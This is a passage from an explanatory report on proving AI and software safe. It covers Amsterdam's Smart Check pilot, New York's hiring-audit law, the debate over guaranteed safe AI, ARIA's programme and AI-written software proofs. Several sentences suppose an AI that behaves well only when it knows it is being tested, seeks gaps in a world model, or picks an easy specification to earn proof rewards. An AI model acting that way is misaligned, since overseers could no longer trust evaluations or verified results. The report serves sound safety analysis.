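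A formal certificate based on the old files would not have prevented this outcome. A Seldonian algorithm, for example, could have approved the revised model without violating its guarantee, which does not cover a changed population or correct for bad labels. A certificate for distribution shift needs a limit on the size of the shift, and the city had no obvious way to set one. Measuring the results on live applications before relying on the system revealed the problem.

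### Published ratios in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check any automated hiring or promotion tool for bias before they use it, and to publish the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

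Few employers published audit results. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black had found results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software counts as a decision tool under the law, and those without such a tool don't have to publish an audit. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which may mean that the tools mostly treated groups similarly, or that employers with worse results chose not to publish them.

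The city's enforcement did not settle the question either. The New York State Comptroller audited it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The criticisms included poor complaint handling and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same number and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These possible violations of the law's requirements are not evidence that 17 tools discriminated. The agency has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

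Even a correct ratio only compares how often groups succeed, and doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable people. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for English. A tool could make this mistake equally often for men and women and still have a perfect ratio.

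The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. Consumer Reports also describes a tutoring company that settled a federal agency's claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Suppose this rule excludes 6% of female applicants and 4% of male ones, and the software accepts everyone else. The ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 94/96, or 0.98, so the software would do very well in the audit despite rejecting applicants by age.

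Combining data can hide a difference that exists at every employer. In some circumstances, the city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that uses data from several companies. Suppose two companies use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 256 of 800 (32%) | 0.53 |
| Company B | 160 of 800 (20%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 0.60 |
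| Both together | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 1.00 |

Women do much worse at both companies, but the combined ratio is perfect because most of them applied to the company that selects more people.

Small groups have the opposite problem, because a ratio can look alarming or reassuring by chance. If a tool selects ten out of 40 applicants from a group, the observed rate is 25%, but the 95% interval for the true rate is about 13% to 41%. If the best-treated group has a rate of 30%, the true ratio could be from about 0.4 to 1.4. The binomial bounds described earlier would show this uncertainty.

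People also use scores in ways that the ratio does not measure. For a scoring tool, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1. The 20 highest scores could still all belong to men, and a recruiter who calls only the top 20 applicants would then call no women.

### Which failures a proof could have caught

A verifier could have found only some of these problems:

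| Problem | How it came to light | Could a proof have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance network does not turn away | Marabou | Yes, and it did |
| Hiring software accused of rejecting people by age | A federal agency's lawsuit | Yes, if someone had specified that age must not matter |
| Interview tool rates German answers as English | A reporter's test | Only with a formula for good English |
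| Smart Check treats groups unequally in use | A live pilot | Only with correct labels and a limit on how much applicants change |
| Employers publish no audit | Researchers and state auditors | No |

The first two problems concern what the software does with a given input, so anyone with access to it could check them. A flip test with ages on either side of the limit would be enough to detect age discrimination of the kind alleged, without a verifier.

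The interview tool measured the wrong thing. Smart Check's problem lay in how future applicants compared with past ones, and the missing audits came from how the law defines its scope and how the city enforced it. Better verifiers would not solve any of these problems, though a certificate that states its assumptions can make one like Smart Check's easier to see. If Amsterdam's developers had written "this result holds if new applicants resemble those in the files", staff would have known what to check in the pilot.

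Someone also has to act on the evidence. Amsterdam had no formal guarantee for Smart Check, but it measured how the system performed in use and stopped using it when the results were bad. New York legally required measurements, but an employer could often publish none without the city noticing.

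## The dispute over proving advanced AI safe

Smart Check did one narrow job, yet Amsterdam could not predict how it would treat new applicants. Some researchers nevertheless want mathematical guarantees for AI systems that could act almost anywhere, including systems more capable than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches with this aim. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

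### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model

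In the braking car example from the section on monitors, the world model was a braking rate and a limit on the camera's error, the specification was "no collision", and the certificate was a few lines of arithmetic. But for an AI system with wide powers, the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should allow for more than will actually happen, as a precaution.

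The guarantee can take several forms. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of such a bound that converges to a correct value as computing time increases, but could still be too low at any particular moment.

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally after public deliberation. Developers of systems above some threshold of capability or danger would have to show that the risk from their system stays within that level.

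They argue that testing alone can't show this. OpenAI and its testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Even honest results can go out of date. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. (By the rule of three, the bound at 95% confidence is three failures per million miles.)

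They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory over trial and error but a weaker one for proof, because engineers calculate loads from an approximate model and add a safety margin rather than prove that a bridge will stand.

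### Objections from the physical world

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in 2024. One is that nobody has produced a guarantee of this kind for a machine in the physical world. No DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can't make smallpox, and no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash. Such proofs would be very valuable, so somebody would probably be selling them if they were practical.

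The nearest precedents are narrower than a proof that advanced AI is safe. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs would not make the software fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

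Dickson also argues that the dangers people worry about most are too complicated to model. He thinks predicting what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the body together, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. For misinformation, it isn't clear what to simulate, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with the wrong caption.

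A model also needs measurements to start from. Google researchers spent years mapping a piece of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the point about biology more bluntly, comparing what a DNA model would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A developer who built only verified tools, and no generally capable AI, would lose out to competitors.

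### Where the two sides disagree

Dickson thought most advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. That describes an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro better than the paper they later wrote with Dalrymple and others, which explicitly allows probabilistic bounds. But proving that the risk from any DNA sequence is at most one in a million requires nearly the same knowledge of biology as proving that it is zero, so allowing probabilistic bounds answers only part of Dickson's objection.

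A better reply is to prove something narrower. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Suppose a synthesiser rejects any order that shares a stretch of 50 letters with a pathogen on a list. Proving that its software always does this requires no model of the human body. The proof would be like the one for the refund checker, and programmers could probably write it today.

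This proof would not cover a new pathogen that is not on the list, or a customer who orders a listed one in 40-letter pieces and joins them together. Dalrymple and colleagues want more than this for DNA synthesis. They want a limit on the risk of harmful applications, and Dickson's objection to that seems only to restate what biologists don't yet know.

Both sides accept that a proof is only as good as its world model. What they dispute is how much confidence anyone can have in the model. The total risk satisfies

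P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

If a verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the total bound is just over 1%. Lowering it substantially requires better evidence for the model, since a tighter proof would barely change it.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several models at once and making them cautious. But more cautious models make safety harder to prove. The proof about the drone, for example, failed once the model allowed stronger gusts. If a model is cautious enough to include everything that might happen, it may be impossible to prove the system safe.

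*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, includes monitors that check whether incoming observations fit the model. These could catch an error in the model before it causes harm, if there is a safe way to stop. Ammann also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

The risk that the model is wrong is especially hard to estimate when the danger comes from a capable AI system. Unlike a physical hazard such as wind, an AI system with a harmful goal might look for gaps in the model, and so might a person using one.

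People also disagree about what to do in the meantime. If nobody knows how to produce a guarantee, requiring developers to supply one effectively bans the most capable systems until somebody does. People who consider those systems dangerous enough may welcome that. Hatfield-Dodds argues that developers who accept such a limit will fall behind competitors who don't.

### ARIA changes course

Safeguarded AI, the programme that Ammann directs, was the main attempt to put these ideas into practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system between the AI and the world.

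By May 2026, frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to software tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It runs until the end of 2027.

Neither reason is a concession to Dickson. Ammann still hopes to cover power grids, medical devices and clinical trials, and the programme funds research on ways to model such systems. But its first applications are in cybersecurity, where the world model is mostly a description of a computer. That is the easiest place to start, and it has a precedent. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard, withstood sustained attempts by professional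 testers to break in. As with the Mars lander, the proofs did not cover whether the helicopter would crash for some other reason.

### Proofs that programs do not crash

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove things about software. Experts had earlier spent years proving that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs, written by its model Claude in a collaboration with the company Theorem, about 123 widely used software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

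The starting point was fuzzing, in which a test program feeds a library huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had such test programs for these libraries. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Take a test program and compile it, together with the library, for a type of processor called RISC-V.
2. Turn "the test found no crash" into a statement about every input under 64 MB: the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).
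3. Have Claude write a proof of this statement for the compiled program.
4. Check the proof with Rocq, a long-established proof checker.

Claude did this for 239 test programs, or entry points. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could establish the same thing. The attempt also revealed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, and Claude wrote fixes for them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, lists hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

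The guarantee covers only the 239 entry points, not everything else a program might use these libraries for. It assumes a simplified Linux machine with a fixed amount of memory, one thread of execution, and a program that contains all its own code. The proofs also don't cover faulty hardware, according to OpenNET. A library that misread a date of birth without crashing would still satisfy the specification.

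The proofs cover RISC-V programs, while most servers and many laptops use x86 processors. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux, which Zellic believes is the first to be published. Both projects work on compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result.

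Code that a proof does not cover can still fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in the proof language Lean. According to a post of the same name on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application's own code. The two bugs found were both in parts the proofs did not cover, and one was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

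### Code and weights

None of this proves anything about what a neural network will output. Programmers wrote the libraries line by line, and "does not crash" has an exact definition. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which the program running it treats as data.

Suppose Claude proved that the software running a language model never crashes on any prompt and does every multiplication correctly, whatever the weights are. Someone could then replace the weights with those of a model trained to lie, and the proof would still be valid. Proving that the model doesn't lie would require a definition of lying and an analysis of the weights themselves, which so far works only for very small language models.

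Verifying the software around a model can still make AI safer. It could make the model's weights harder to steal, or an agent's restricted environment harder to escape. It could also remove bugs from a policy checker like the one that approves refunds.

A June 2026 RAND study by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving concerns this kind of protection. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. A favourable answer would therefore not mean that experts expect proofs about how models behave.

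The study reportedly draws on 23 experts, which is too few for precise percentages. If 15 of 23 agreed with some statement, the 95% interval for the share of all such experts would run from about 43% to 84%. That interval assumes a random sample, but experts who agree to answer questions about formal methods may well be unusually keen on those methods. The study came out four months before the proofs for the 123 libraries, so any estimates of cost or difficulty may already be out of date.

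### Is specification now the bottleneck?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. The hard part would then be making sure the proved property is the one people care about.

The first half of this has held up well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an 11-day effort to turn the theorem's proof into a form that a computer can check. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that verification has gone mainstream, but doesn't gain much confidence in a system from hearing that it is "formally verified".

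According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files behind OpenAI's mathematics papers (13%) did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. The checker had not made a mistake, because it checks only whether a proof establishes the statement in the file.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain how such a mismatch can arise. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their examples come from other people's research. In one, a language model had to translate a wrong piece of algebra into Lean:

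if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation added the condition that x is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural-number power of 3 equals 5, so the "if" part is never true. A statement of the form "if A, then B" holds automatically when A is impossible, so the added condition turned the false claim into a theorem. The researchers found silent changes of this kind in every specialised translation model they tested.

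In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well-formed, but only 60.5% of its translations were faithful to the original.

The same happens with descriptions of software. Researchers asked Claude to model the part of the Etcd database that keeps several computers in agreement, which uses a well-known method called Raft. Claude essentially returned the description of Raft from the original paper. This description passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

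People can also apply the label "verified" to more than anyone has proved. In 2025, a company announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation was done correctly. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification had covered strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

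But the bottleneck is sometimes the proof rather than the specification. Specification was the easy part for the 123 libraries, because the fuzz tests already existed and everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash. Claude could not prove some programs correct, and Anthropic is also publishing the specifications for those programs. Proofs about neural networks still take a lot of computation even when the specification fits on one line, as it does for local robustness. Kleppmann's forecast is best read as applying to ordinary software and to properties more ambitious than not crashing.

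### Reviewing what a proof is about

An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to choose a specification that is easy to meet, like the one that Smith's factoring program satisfied by returning 1 and the number itself. One precaution is to settle the specification first and not let the agent change it. OpenNET puts the proofs for the 123 libraries at about 180 million lines, and Keles speaks of a billion. Rocq checks the proofs, but people still have to read the specification, which is a manageable task, and the model of the machine.

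A reviewer can also test the specification on deliberately wrong programs to see whether it rules them out. Checking that at least one input satisfies all the assumptions would have exposed the theorem about 3ˣ = 5.

Another test is to compare the formal description with the system it describes. As part of the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases. According to OpenNET, the remaining differences, about 850, were known edge cases.

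Having a second AI model review the specification is not enough by itself. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI-written specifications accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and the AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Ammann's programme is therefore funding tools that show human reviewers the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification.

For the systems that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind, careful reading won't settle everything, because people may disagree about what the specification should be. Ammann's example is a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose a power grid has a 2% chance of a major blackout each year, and an AI controller would reduce it to 1.5%. The controller meets the requirement "no more dangerous than doing nothing" but fails "at most a 1% chance of a blackout", even though it makes the grid safer.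 A verifier could prove both results, but somebody would still have to decide which requirement should apply.
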